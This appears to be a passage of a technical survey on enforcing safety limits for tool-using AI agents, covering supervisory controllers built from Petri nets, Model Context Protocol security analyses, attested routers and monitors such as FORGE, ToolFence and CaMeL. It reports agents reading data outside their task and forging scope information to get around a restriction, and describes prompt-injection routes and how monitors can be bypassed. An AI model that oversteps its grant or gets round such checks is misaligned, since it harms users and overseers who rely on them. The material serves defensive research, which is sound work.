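The supervisor enables deploy only after it receives "clear". The adversary can no longer hide a freeze that was in force when the incident system replied, but it can still block every deployment by dropping the replies. In the terms used earlier, the largest language now satisfies the rule, but the smallest contains no deployments.

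The reply must be newer than the nonce, so its contents are at most five seconds old when the supervisor accepts it. The supervisor can still miss a freeze that begins after the reply leaves the incident system. This check uses only the supervisor's own clock, whereas a timestamp chosen by the sender would require the two clocks to agree.

| Protection | What the supervisor may receive during a freeze | What it may receive without a freeze |
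|---|---|---|
| None | Any message, or nothing | Any message, or nothing |
| Authentication tag | The freeze report, once or repeatedly, or nothing | An old freeze report, or nothing |
| Tag and sequence number | The freeze report, possibly late, or nothing | Nothing |
| Tag, nonce and deadline | "Freeze" or a timeout | "Clear" or a timeout |
| Tag, nonce and deadline, with a corrupt incident system | "Freeze", "clear" or a timeout | "Freeze", "clear" or a timeout |

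Gu and Zhu's proof assumes an authenticated report of every relevant outside event. Tags meet only part of this assumption, because they can authenticate reports but cannot ensure that every report arrives.

### Genuine signatures on false reports

The last row of the table describes an adversary that holds the key. A corrupt incident system can put a valid tag on "clear" during a freeze, and checking the tag will not show that the status is false. Digital signatures have the same limit, though unlike shared-key tags, they can be verified by anyone with the public key but created only by the holder of the private key.

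In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) extend this point to honest sources whose messages pass through other software. In their example, a policy gateway approves a payment to a merchant's alias. The adapter that converts the request into the payment service's format then replaces the alias with the attacker's bank account and signs the result. The signature correctly identifies the adapter but does not show that the account belongs to the merchant. Zheng and Yang therefore require separate signed evidence from a trusted directory that links the alias to the account. The final permission to act specifies the exact action, expires, and can be used only once.

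In tests by Zheng and Yang, who founded the company ZAST.AI, the full design prevented all 2,560 attacks, while the strongest incomplete version allowed harm in 65.6 per cent of them. Zheng and Yang describe these as deterministic conformance tests rather than estimates of real attack rates, and state that the design does not establish whether information from a trusted source or directory is true.

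The protection a signature gives therefore depends on where the report is signed. In the earlier example, five freeze monitors sent their reports through two gateways, one of which might be corrupt. If each honest monitor signs its own numbered reports, a corrupt gateway can only withhold or delay them. If the gateways sign instead, a corrupt one can still invent every report it sends.

### Models of agent protocols

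The Model Context Protocol is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. A host application contains a client, which connects to servers that offer tools and data. The client requests a server's list of tools and then sends it calls. The messages use the JSON-RPC format and travel either between programs on one machine or over the web.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, analysed this protocol and four others. They add three abilities to the Dolev–Yao adversary:

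- **Prompt injection:** it can put instructions in tool output.
- **Capability inflation:** it can forge or exaggerate the description of what a tool or agent may do.
- **Delegation amplification:** it can pass on more authority than an agent originally received.

The first ability departs most from the classical model. An ordinary protocol specifies how a recipient responds to each message, but a language model may act on instructions in a message that should contain only data.

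Zheng and Zhang extracted requirements from the protocols' documents, including 37 clauses for the Model Context Protocol. They translated these into TLA+, a language for describing a system's initial state and permitted steps. The program TLC then explored every reachable state of a small version of each system and, if a state broke a security rule, returned the steps that led to it. The models separate the protocol's own steps, accidents such as an expired credential, and the adversary's actions, so a reader can see whether a failure requires an attack.

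One rule requires delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A], which means that agent A cannot give agent B a capability that A did not have. Checks of eleven principles against five protocols found 33 violations among the 55 combinations. Five models in which protocols or servers work together broke 20 of 21 further rules. In one case, hostile tool output passed through a bridge between two protocols and led to an agent on the other side gaining authority beyond its original grant.

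A violation in these models may not be an exploitable bug. Some of the eleven principles do not appear in the protocols' own documents, so a model will violate one of them if it gives the adversary an action and includes nothing to stop that action. Zheng and Zhang label these cases separately from breaches of a protocol's stated requirements. The models contain only two or three agents and two capabilities, so a principle that holds in them might fail in a larger system. Zheng and Zhang also have not published some implementation findings while the affected developers respond.

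### AttestMCP

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found that the December 2024 specification of the Model Context Protocol had no message-level authentication, integrity checks or replay protection. It relied on the encrypted connection, which protects messages from outsiders but not from a corrupt server at the other end. Servers declared their own capabilities without proof. They could also use a feature called sampling to send prompts to the client's model, and none of the three host applications examined distinguished these prompts from the user's. Output from one server could also influence calls to another.

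Their proposed extension, AttestMCP, responds with several measures:

- A certificate from an outside authority lists the capabilities a server may use.
- Each message carries a tag computed with HMAC-SHA256, a standard algorithm for message authentication.
- Each message also carries a timestamp and a nonce. The client rejects timestamps that have passed a 30-second limit and remembers 1,000 nonces for each server.
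- A label on each sampling request identifies the server that sent it.
- The user must approve any flow of information from one server to another.

With these settings, the replay protection could fail at high message rates. A server that sends more than about 33 messages per second would fill the list of nonces in under 30 seconds. If the client then discarded the oldest ones, the adversary could replay messages whose timestamps were still valid.

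Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios with five servers and three language models. With AttestMCP, the overall attack success rate fell from 52.8 to 12.4 per cent.

| Attack | Success without AttestMCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attack spreading between servers | 61.3% | 8.7% |
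| Prompts sent through sampling | 67.2% | 11.3% |

These results are weak evidence that message authentication in particular works. The adversary controls a server or the content it retrieves, and a corrupt server with a valid certificate can compute valid tags. The results are also broken down by attack rather than by protection, so they don't show how much of the fall came from tags, certificates or user approval.

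The reported figures may also be inconsistent. By default, AttestMCP asks the user before data moves between servers. In a separate comparison, that policy reduced cross-server attacks only to 31.7 per cent, with 87.4 per cent of tasks completed. Forbidding all such movement reduced them to 8.7 per cent, but only 61.8 per cent of tasks were completed. AttestMCP's reported rate matches that of the stricter policy, though its other protections might explain this. The overall rates are harder to explain. If the four attack types cover all the scenarios, any mix of them that averages 52.8 per cent before the change must average at least 13.8 per cent after it, but the reported figure is 12.4 per cent.

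Maloyan and Namiot assume that users read each approval request carefully. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, and they had not formally verified the extension.

### The current specification

Both analyses predate the protocol version released on 28 July 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) list several revisions that affect the findings. A server can now send a sampling request only in its reply to a client's call, which ties the request to a particular server. The developers have also deprecated sampling, but they promise in the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) to keep it working for at least twelve months.

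The new version removes sessions from the protocol, so Zheng and Zhang's rule that closing a session must revoke its credentials no longer applies at the protocol level. To keep data between calls, a server instead issues an identifier, called a handle, which the model sends back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page advises servers to check the caller's authorisation each time. If a server does not authenticate its callers, any party that obtains the handle can use it, including a router that reads the agent's messages.

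The same page requires servers to sanitise their output but only recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. The mandatory rule gives no protection against a corrupt server, because the adversary is the one who has to follow it. The list of changes includes stronger checks on login credentials, but no signatures or nonces for tool results.

The specification recommends timeouts for tool calls, which supply the deadline described above. However, a timeout does not show whether the tool acted. The new version no longer redelivers messages from a broken response stream, and the client must repeat the lost request under a new request number. If the connection breaks after a deployment but before the confirmation arrives, the repeated request could trigger a second deployment. To prevent this, the client can create an identifier for the deployment and send it with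 both requests, and the deployment service can refuse to perform the same deployment twice.

### Attested model routers

Encryption protects a message only until software decrypts it. An API router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens another to the model provider, so it can read and rewrite all the traffic between them. Researchers have documented routers that do so. These changes would be detectable if the provider authenticated its messages, but that requires the provider's cooperation.

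*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a router called AEGIS that does not need this cooperation. The part that handles readable messages runs in an enclave, a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's operating system. The rest of the router, including billing and the choice of account, remains on the operator's untrusted machine.

The client first has to decide which enclave program to trust. It audits the published source code, builds the program itself and checks that the program's cryptographic hash, called its measurement, matches the published one. It also checks the operator's signature and a public log of releases, then stores the measurement.

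At the start of each session, the client sends a fresh nonce. The enclave returns a statement signed by the hardware platform, and the client checks that

- the platform's signature is valid and debugging is off;
- the measurement matches the stored one;
- the statement contains the nonce, so it is not a replay;
- the statement contains a hash of the certificate for the current connection.

The last check prevents the operator from presenting a genuine enclave's statement while terminating the connection elsewhere. The client sends its request only after every check succeeds. The enclave then forwards the request and response unchanged, and can send them only to destinations fixed in its program.

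AEGIS stops the router's operator from replacing or inserting content, but not from deleting it. The operator can still make a request fail or cut a response short. A missing end marker reveals the cut, but an agent that acts on a response as it arrives may already have executed the first of two tool calls. The operator can also see message sizes, timing and token counts.

Xie and colleagues prove bounds on the operator's chance of altering or redirecting a message, assuming secure connections, sound enclave hardware and a program that behaves as the audit concluded. They have not yet verified by machine that the program leaks nothing through its outputs to the operator. The part of the program that handles readable messages has 851 lines, which is short enough to audit, but an audit can still miss faults. In a small trial with ten planted faults, one coding agent found eight and another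 found all ten.

The client must also trust its own checking software, the authorities that certify the provider's web address, and the hardware's resistance to physical and side-channel attacks. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and its model are honest. The enclave does not check whether tool results are true, so if a corrupt build server reports that failed tests passed, AEGIS delivers that report to the model unchanged.

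## Designing permissions from an attack model

A designer must protect the reports that reach a supervisor and also decide which actions each report permits. Gu and Zhu derive these permissions from a model of the workflow. Their proof assumes that the reports are true, so the method must be extended if the adversary can forge or suppress them.

### Approvals that the agent spends

The three-state supervisor described earlier records only whether a reviewer has approved the release. If the agent could deploy several times, one approval would authorise every deployment. An automaton could count unused approvals, but it would need a separate state for each number, so its designer would have to set a maximum in advance.

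Gu and Zhu use a Petri net, which can count without a fixed maximum. A Petri net consists of places, which hold marks, and transitions, which remove and add marks. In the harness, a mark represents a fact such as an unused approval or one remaining tool call, and a transition represents an action or an outside event. The harness records the current state as the number of marks in each place, called the marking.

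Let m(p) be the number of marks in place p. A transition t removes Pre(p, t) marks from p and adds Post(p, t). It is enabled if every place holds enough marks:

m(p) ≥ Pre(p, t) for every place p

When t fires, the new marking mₜ is

mₜ(p) = m(p) − Pre(p, t) + Post(p, t)

Suppose the place "approved" starts empty, each approval adds one mark and each deployment removes one. After any run,

m(approved) = number of approvals − number of deployments ≥ 0

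A place cannot hold a negative number of marks, so deployments cannot outnumber approvals, however long the run is. After "approve, deploy", a second deployment has no mark to remove, so the harness refuses it. Removing a mark for each deployment stops the agent from using one approval twice, but an adversary could still add a second mark by delivering the approval report twice, so the harness also has to reject repeated reports.

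For each condition, the designer chooses whether an action uses it up or only checks it. Starting a rollout uses up the approval but only checks that no freeze is in force, because the absence of a freeze should still hold afterwards. Marks can also carry data. If each approval mark carries the cryptographic hash of the approved build, and deployment requires a mark that matches the hash of the build being released, the agent cannot use an approval for one build to release another.

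One extra place can enforce any rule that keeps a weighted sum of event counts at or below a limit β:

Σₜ η(t)·y(t) ≤ β

y(t) is the number of times t has fired, and η(t) is the weight of t. The place starts with β marks. Each firing of t removes η(t) of them, or adds marks if the weight is negative. For a budget of 20 tool calls, β is 20 and each call has weight 1.

Such a place can run out of marks before the agent has finished its task. It also works only if the harness can refuse the events that would break the rule. The harness cannot stop an incident from ending the "no freeze" condition, so a rule about freezes needs a further computation.

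### Four checks on each proposal

A proposal u is text, and the harness admits it exactly when four conditions hold:

α(u, m) = t ≠ ⊥, V(u, t, m) = 1, t ∈ En(m) and t ∈ S(m)

Here t is the transition that the interface α finds in the text, and ⊥ means that the text names no action open to this agent. V is the validator's verdict, En(m) is the set of transitions enabled at the current marking, and S(m) is the set that the supervisor permits. For the release agent, each check might refuse a different proposal:

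| Check | Refused proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | "Approve release 41" | Only the reviewer can approve, so the agent has no such action |
| Validator | Deploy to a server outside the allowlist | The content of the call breaks a fixed rule |
| Enabled transition | Deploy before any approval | There is no approval mark to spend |
| Supervisor | Publish a finished rollout during a freeze | The net allows the step, but it leads to a forbidden marking |

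The last two checks use only t and m, so the wording of an injected instruction cannot influence them. If an outside event matches no enabled transition, the harness stops admitting actions and calls in a person, because its record may no longer describe the system.

Gu and Zhu tested the third check in a simulation in which a script replaced the language model. The script proposed the correct next step most of the time. With probability 0.15 it proposed a later step too early, and with an adjustable probability of up to 0.5 it followed an injected instruction to deploy at once. They ran 10,000 episodes at each setting.

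Even without injections, about 15 per cent of episodes ended in an unauthorised deployment when nothing checked the proposals. A classifier that blocked 70 or 90 per cent of injected proposals made no difference to that figure, because a well-meaning agent's premature proposal contains nothing malicious to detect. The harness allowed no unauthorised deployment at any setting, because its rule never enables deployment without an approval mark. It completed every task but refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per episode. The simulation had no incidents or failed tests, so it is not evidence about the supervisor's check or about how a real model behaves after a refusal.

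### Markings that lead to harm or to a dead end

To build the supervisor, the designer lists the forbidden markings and the terminal markings, at which a run is finished. A program starts with all reachable markings except the forbidden ones and repeats two steps:

1. Remove every marking from which an uncontrollable event can lead to a marking outside the set.
2. Remove every marking from which no path inside the set leads to a terminal marking.

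The program has to alternate between the two steps because removing a dead end can make another marking unsafe. This happens when an uncontrollable event can lead from that marking to the removed one. The program stops when neither step removes anything.

Let G be the remaining set. The supervisor permits a controllable transition t at marking m exactly when mₜ belongs to G. Gu and Zhu prove, by adapting results of Ramadge and Wonham, that a safe and nonblocking supervisor exists if and only if the initial marking belongs to G. In that case, the supervisor defined by G is safe, nonblocking and maximally permissive.

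Computing G takes time of order |Q|²|T|, where |Q| is the number of reachable markings and |T| is the number of transitions. The designer does this once, before the agent runs, and each later decision is a table lookup. The computation requires a finite set of markings, so the designer must limit the number of marks in each place, even though the counting rules work without such a limit. The number of markings can grow exponentially with the size of the net.

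### A step that the supervisor can refuse after the rollout begins

Gu and Zhu's release net has 20 places and 18 transitions. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, requests a review, and starts a rollout after approval. The forbidden markings are those in which a release went live during a freeze. In the simplest version, a rollout goes live by itself some time after it starts.

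Suppose the harness also cannot control test results or the reviewer's decision. The computation then works backwards from the harm:

| Marking removed | Reason |
|---|---|
| A release went live during a freeze | This marking is forbidden |
| A rollout is under way during a freeze | The rollout can go live by itself |
| A rollout is under way without a freeze | An incident can start a freeze before the rollout finishes |
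| A release has approval, but its rollout has not started | The only way forward is to start a rollout, which leads to a removed marking |
| A release is under review | The reviewer may approve it |
| Every earlier marking, including the initial one | Each leads to a dead end or to an event the harness cannot refuse |

Only the six terminal markings remain, so no supervisor can be both safe and nonblocking. Adding a step that returns an unusable approval to a person would let runs finish but would not make any deployment safe.

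Gu and Zhu compare five versions of the net. For this comparison, they let the supervisor refuse test results and approvals, which makes its task easier.

| Version of the rollout | Reachable markings | Markings in G | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phase, completion refusable, permanent freeze | 27 | 22 | No |
| The same, with an abort step | 28 | 25 | No |
| The same, with an abort step and freezes that can end | 30 | 28 | Yes |
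| The same, but completion not refusable | 30 | 24 | No |
| Two phases, completion not refusable | 32 | 30 | Yes |

The third version appears to work only because the model lets the supervisor stop a rollout from completing. In a real system, the deployment infrastructure finishes the rollout without the agent's approval. Once the model reflects this, an abort step doesn't help, because the rollout may go live before the abort takes effect.

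The two-phase version solves the problem because the rollout only prepares the new software. A separate publish step makes it live, and the supervisor blocks that step during a freeze. The computation removes only the two forbidden markings, even when test results and reviews are uncontrollable.

In the model, publishing is instantaneous. If publishing takes ten minutes and the harness cannot stop it, a freeze can begin during that time and the original problem returns. The second phase therefore needs to be either a single quick switch or a series of small steps that the harness can block one by one.

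### From the net to the running system

A proof about markings covers the real system only if the markings describe it correctly. Gu and Zhu state four assumptions under which safety transfers, and they divide the last into two parts. None is optional, as these examples show:

| Assumption | What it requires | Failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| A1, initial correspondence | The record matches the system at the start | The record begins with an approval that nobody gave |
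| A2, step simulation | Each admitted action or reported event changes the record and the system in matching ways | The interface treats a call that deletes the production database as one that deletes a test copy |
| A3, safety reflection | Every marking that is not forbidden describes a safe system | The designer forgot to forbid markings that represent a leaked credential |
| A4(a), mediation of actions | The agent cannot take a consequential action without passing the four checks | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line |
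| A4(b), mediation of events | Every outside event is authenticated and enters the record | An incident freezes releases, but the harness never hears of it and admits a release |

The proof is by induction on the system's steps. The record is correct at the start and remains correct after each step, and a safe supervisor never lets it become a forbidden marking, whatever the model proposes.

A designer can meet A4(a) by confining the agent to a sandbox and giving the tools' credentials only to a trusted broker. Gu and Zhu point out that sandboxing cannot enforce A4(b). The harness receives the responses to calls it executes, and it can require reviewers to enter decisions through its own authenticated interface. Other events, such as an incident or a completed rollout, reach the harness only if their source reports them.

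Those reports also have to arrive before the harness admits the next action. A missing report cannot trigger the harness's emergency stop, because the harness has nothing to compare with the record. A late incident report does not trigger it either, because an incident can happen at any time. Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness ask the source of freezes for its status before admitting a release.

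A2 requires that the harness process actions and events one at a time, that an admitted action take effect before any outside event intervenes, and that the harness record an event only after it has happened. A forged approval violates the last requirement, and so does a false test result from a corrupt build server, even if the server authenticates it correctly. A suppressed freeze report violates A4(b). The proof therefore protects against a manipulated proposer but not against corrupted reports.

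### Permissions that depend on doubtful reports

If an adversary can corrupt reports, the harness no longer knows the true marking. However, an attack model gives the set C(y) of all markings that could be true after the harness has received the reports y. The harness can then apply the last two checks to the whole set, and admit t only if

t ∈ En(m) and mₜ ∈ G for every m ∈ C(y)

This rule and the table of permissions below combine Gu and Zhu's harness with the theory of corrupted observations. Neither source proves them, and Gu and Zhu leave partly observed markings to future work. If the attack model is correct and the adversary cannot alter admitted commands, the true marking belongs to C(y), so every admitted action passes both original checks at the true marking, which keeps the system within G. The rule does not guarantee that tasks finish, because it may refuse every useful action.

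Those refusals show which reports need protection. If an adversary can forge approvals, C(y) always contains a marking without an approval, so the harness never starts a rollout. If an adversary can suppress freeze reports, C(y) always contains a marking with a freeze, so the harness never publishes. Protecting a report removes the corresponding markings from C(y).

| Permission | Report it depends on | Who could forge or suppress the report | Remedy |
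|---|---|---|---|
| Request a review | Test and scan results for this build | The build server or scanner could forge a pass, and a network attacker could drop a result | Duplicate: require passes from two separately controlled servers. Refuse by default if either is missing |
| Start a rollout | A reviewer's approval | The agent, a router or any other software that relays the decision | Authenticate: the reviewer signs the build's hash, and the rollout spends the approval |
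| Publish | Completion of the rollout for the approved build | The deployment service could report completion too early or prepare a different build | Re-query: ask the target machines for the hash of the software they hold |
| Publish | Absence of a freeze | A network attacker could suppress a freeze report, and the incident system could give a false status | Re-query immediately before publishing, and refuse by default without a reply. Duplicate the source if it may be corrupt |
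| Discard a prepared rollout | Presence of a freeze | Anyone who can forge a freeze report could make the agent discard legitimate work | Authenticate the freeze. Refuse by default and leave the rollout unpublished |
| Repeat a rollout command that received no reply | Outcome of the first command | A network attacker could drop the confirmation | Re-query, using an identifier for the rollout. Treat the approval as spent until the answer arrives |

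The limit of one rollout per change window needs no row if the harness keeps the count in its own record, because an attacker outside the harness then has no report to forge.

Each remedy depends on who controls the source. As with the freeze monitors, requiring two build servers to agree stops one corrupt server from passing a bad build but lets either server block a good one. Even two honest servers offer little protection if both download their tests from a repository that the adversary can edit.

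Inspecting tools before use can lower the risk of a corrupt source. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) consider tools with harmless descriptions and malicious code. They tested their system on 16 tools, half of them malicious. Its logic-based policy classified 88 per cent correctly when it used descriptions, system calls and observed effects. Adding source-code analysis exposed more risky behaviour but also led the policy to block more harmless tools. The test was small and the policy made some errors, so the result does not justify trusting every tool that passes.

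The freeze row also suggests a change to the net itself. In Gu and Zhu's version, the "no freeze" place starts with a mark that only an incident report removes, so publishing remains possible if the adversary suppresses that report. A designer could instead start with an empty place called "clear". The incident system's authenticated "clear" reply adds a mark, publishing consumes it, and the harness's own clock removes any unused mark after five seconds. Suppressing messages then leaves the place empty and blocks publication.

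Gu and Zhu's timing requirement implies that the publishing service would have to check for a freeze and publish in one indivisible step to rule out a freeze that begins within those five seconds.

### Other places to enforce a boundary

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training alone cannot guarantee that a model will separate instructions from data, because an attacker can imitate any wording or role marker the model uses to recognise trusted text. They propose that trusted software outside the model attach an unforgeable origin tag to each input and decide which actions may run. They argue that a successful imitation must exist, but do not establish how hard it is to find.

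Other designs also enforce their limits outside the agent's main model, but they control different things:

- Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, restrict whose data the agent can read.
- Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, check which earlier events may have influenced an action.
- Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, check where each sensitive argument of a tool call came from.
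- CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, plans the agent's steps from the user's request and keeps untrusted data from changing that plan.

| Design | What it guarantees or enforces | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and Zhu | No sequence of proposals leads to a forbidden state | True and timely reports, the interface and the model of the workflow |
| Baig and colleagues | A session returns data only from customers its credential covers | The signing key, the server's code and the absence of another route to the data |
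| Palumbo and colleagues | No action runs if the policy denies it | Interception of every relevant action, and accurate facts about events |
| Li and colleagues | A call must match a grant in its tool, sensitive arguments, stage and number of uses | The user's request, the named data sources and the language models that write and extend grants |
| CaMeL | Untrusted data cannot change the planned flow of control | The user's request, the planner and the program that executes the plan |

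### Taking a choice away from the agent

Baig and colleagues study services, such as a database shared by several hotels, that hold data for many customers, called tenants. A tool in such a service usually accepts a tenant's identifier as an argument and checks that the caller may access that tenant. This check works for ordinary software, whose code determines the identifier, but a language model may take the identifier from text that an attacker wrote. If the user's credential covers several hotels, the check succeeds for all of them, including those irrelevant to the task.

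In one threat model, the adversary completely controls which tools the agent calls and with what arguments. The defence removes the tenant argument from the tools. The server instead works out the permitted tenants from a signed credential and applies the restriction below the tool, in the database or in a single module that handles all queries. No tool call can then name another tenant, whatever the model outputs.

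Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 trials that gave the agent a plausible reason to read data outside its task, it tried 26 times, and every attempt got through when the tool used an ordinary checked argument. Removing the argument left the agent no way to express the request in a tool call. But in 12 of 56 trials the agent got around this restriction by forging scope information it could write to, so the credential also has to be outside the agent's reach.

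The defence can also slow the database. Filtering by a set of permitted tenants made a query take 57 times as long when the form of the query prevented the database from using its index. A different query restored fast access where the tenant was indexed.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the design may suggest, because it allows a session to read data from every tenant its credential covers. An attacker could reach the same tenants through a correctly checked argument. The benefit therefore depends on limiting the credential to the tenants the task needs. Reading the credential can also introduce errors. During development, a parser accepted digits from several writing systems, so group names that looked different to an administrator could refer to the same tenant. Gu and Zhu similarly expect the interface to be the most error-prone part of their harness.

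### Policies on the origin of information

Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE that records messages, tool calls and results as a graph. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. Before an action runs, the monitor evaluates rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying facts. One example is

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

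This rule blocks any action a that sends information outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Further rules pass the "tainted" and "secret" labels along the arrows, so a label still applies after several steps. An unnecessary arrow can cause a needless refusal, and the rules can miss a dangerous dependency if its arrow is left out.

The monitor can also check approvals. In one experiment, agents had to obtain a supervisor's approval before querying a database of drug labels. Without the monitor, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials, and with it they made none. The monitor's rule checks only that the agent's session contains an approval (in Gu and Zhu's terms, it tests the approval without spending it), so a single approval can cover several queries.

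Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. All the configurations below repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The information-flow policy blocks consequential actions once untrusted content enters the agent's context. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested the action and where its target came from.

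| Configuration | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| With the information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.18 s |
| With the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.70 s |

Agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance policy as under the information-flow policy, and the provenance policy stopped almost as many attacks. It still lowered ordinary task completion by 21 percentage points. Palumbo and colleagues report that it raised the median running time by about 6 per cent and the mean by 30 per cent.

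FORGE's guarantee covers only the policy it enforces and the actions it intercepts, so an agent can bypass it by opening a network connection through uninstrumented code. The guarantee also requires accurate facts about events, an assumption similar to the one Gu and Zhu make about reports. If a trusted build server falsely reports a pass, the graph correctly records the report's source, and a policy that accepts that source will allow the next step.

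### Checking the arguments of permitted calls

A list of permitted tools cannot detect an attack that uses the right tool with the wrong argument. In Li and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and an attacker substitutes another account without changing the tool or the amount.

Before the task starts, a language model writes a set of grants based only on the user's request and trusted tool definitions. Each grant specifies a tool, its effect, the number of uses allowed and a source for every sensitive argument. The source may be the request or a specific field in the output of a named tool. A monitor based on a Petri net then checks every call without using a language model. If the monitor permits a call, it reserves one use and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unknown. When a legitimate step has no grant, a separate language model may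 approve a new one.

To see what each part of a grant contributes, Li and colleagues tested 285 unauthorised proposals. Checking only the tool let through 254. Also checking the source of the arguments reduced this to 231, adding the stage of the task reduced it to 118, and adding the number of uses reduced it to five. The last two reductions partly reflect the choice of test cases, because Li and colleagues deliberately included calls made at the wrong stage and calls that reused an exhausted grant. In a separate experiment with a different mix of attacks, removing the argument checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent.

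On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2 per cent to zero, while ordinary task completion fell from 66.3 to 64.3 per cent. In 200 timed runs, the mean time rose from 6.31 to 10.3 seconds. With the same model, 29.4 per cent of attacks still succeeded on AgentLAB, which spreads an attack over many apparently legitimate steps. Li and colleagues attribute some failures to their reviewing model, which could approve overly broad grants when the attacker made a harmful action look necessary.

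All five remaining errors in the grant test came from a task in which the user's request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The account number had the required origin, so the check passed. A similar failure can occur when a grant takes an argument from a tool's output. If an adversary changes the account number inside the bill named in the grant, the new number will pass ToolFence's check because it still comes from the specified source.

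### Separating control flow from untrusted data

In CaMeL, as Li and colleagues describe it, a privileged language model plans from the user's request, and a quarantined one processes untrusted data. A custom interpreter executes the plan and tags each value with its source and permitted readers. An instruction hidden in a document therefore cannot add a step to the plan.

In tests by Li and colleagues, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL. With Qwen3-max, however, CaMeL completed only 43.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3 per cent for an undefended agent, and took 12.95 times as long. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing design and used the same model for both of CaMeL's roles, so another implementation might perform differently. On AgentLAB, 35.2 per cent of attacks succeeded.

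A fixed plan can still take the wrong branch. If the plan is to request approval when the tests pass and stop when they fail, an adversary who forges the test result can choose the branch without adding any instruction. CaMeL's tags can show that the result came from the build server, but not that the tests passed.

Gu and Zhu's guarantee likewise covers only which actions occur, in what order and how often. A permitted deployment can still contain a backdoor, a permitted message can still leak a secret, and a reviewer can still approve a malicious build by mistake. They leave call arguments to the validator, which they do not analyse, and to checks such as tests and human review. Binding an approval to a build's hash ensures only that the agent releases the build the reviewer approved, which may itself be malicious. Bhattarai and Vu also distinguish preventing unauthorised actions from preventing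 all harm, since a user who is allowed to send email can still send something harmful.

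## What changes when the agent is probabilistic

A language model usually samples its actions from a probability distribution, so the same messages can lead to different actions on different runs. Whether a theorem about supervisors still holds then depends on whether the model decides which actions are allowed or only proposes them.

### The model as supervisor and as proposer

The theorem of Wakaiki and colleagues applies to a supervisor that always enables the same events after the same delivered string. If a language model instead reads the messages and decides whether a deployment may go ahead, it allows the deployment with some probability q(y) after a string y. Exact enforcement requires q(y) to be 1 whenever the rule permits deployment and 0 whenever the rule forbids it. If q(y) is 0.001 during a freeze, a forbidden deployment can happen, and the theorem no longer applies to the system.

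Turning off random sampling makes a model's decisions more repeatable, but it does not make them follow the rules in its instructions. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested an agent that plans maintenance for simulated jet engines. Its instructions contained a rule for choosing between immediate maintenance, an inspection and no action, based on an estimate of the engine's remaining life. With random sampling turned off, the model, Qwen3-14B, gave a different answer from the rule's on 41 per cent of 300 queries that involved no attack.

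The theorems still apply if the model only proposes actions and a fixed supervisor decides which ones are allowed. Gu and Zhu's safety proof covers every sequence of proposals, including any that random sampling produces.

The probabilities do affect whether the agent finishes its task. A nonblocking supervisor guarantees that a path to the end exists, but the agent may never take it. Gu and Zhu show that a nonblocking run finishes with probability one if the agent's proposals depend only on the current marking, every permitted action has some chance of being proposed, and a similar assumption holds for outside events. An agent that never requests a review breaks the second condition and leaves the release unfinished, though it stays safe.

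Some designs add a second language model as a supervisor that reviews the first one's tool calls. Bhattarai and Vu point out that this supervisor is still probabilistic if it reads the same mixture of trusted and untrusted text. It may stop many attacks, but it can't supply the fixed decision rule that the theorems require. ToolFence combines a fixed monitor with a language model that can add to the grants the monitor enforces.

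### What a finite model leaves out

A supervisor decides about events, but the agent produces text of any length. Gu and Zhu keep their net finite by representing each document only by a label from a fixed list, such as the class of an email. Finer labels preserve more detail but enlarge the net. An action that takes one of 50 builds, one of ten servers and one of seven release windows as arguments can need 3,500 separate transitions.

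Some component also has to choose the label, which requires judging what the text means. Code that searches for the word "freeze" would miss an incident report that might read "we are holding everything until the database recovers". A language model would probably understand the sentence, but relying on the model would put a probabilistic decision inside the trusted harness.

An attacker can exploit whatever the labels omit. ConfGuard compares the urgency of the proposed maintenance with the rule and ignores most other details of the work order. Arunkumar and colleagues planted documents that left the urgency correct and changed another field, such as the part number or the technician's certification. With all of ConfGuard's checks running, these attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time. Adding a separate monitor that escalated calls when such fields came from retrieved text reduced the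 success rate to zero.

The marking also predicts poorly what the model will do next. Two release agents may both have a prepared rollout and no freeze, but one may still have in its context an injected instruction that it read an hour earlier. The supervisor can safely treat both agents alike because the rule permits the same actions for both, but a forecast of their next proposals has to account for the injected instruction.

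A provider may replace the model without changing anything in the net. The safety proof still holds because it does not depend on the model's probabilities, but a measured failure rate may no longer apply. Changing the prompt can also alter the rate. When Arunkumar and colleagues left the decision rule out of the prompt, Qwen3-14B's error rate on unattacked queries was 68 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when the rule was included.

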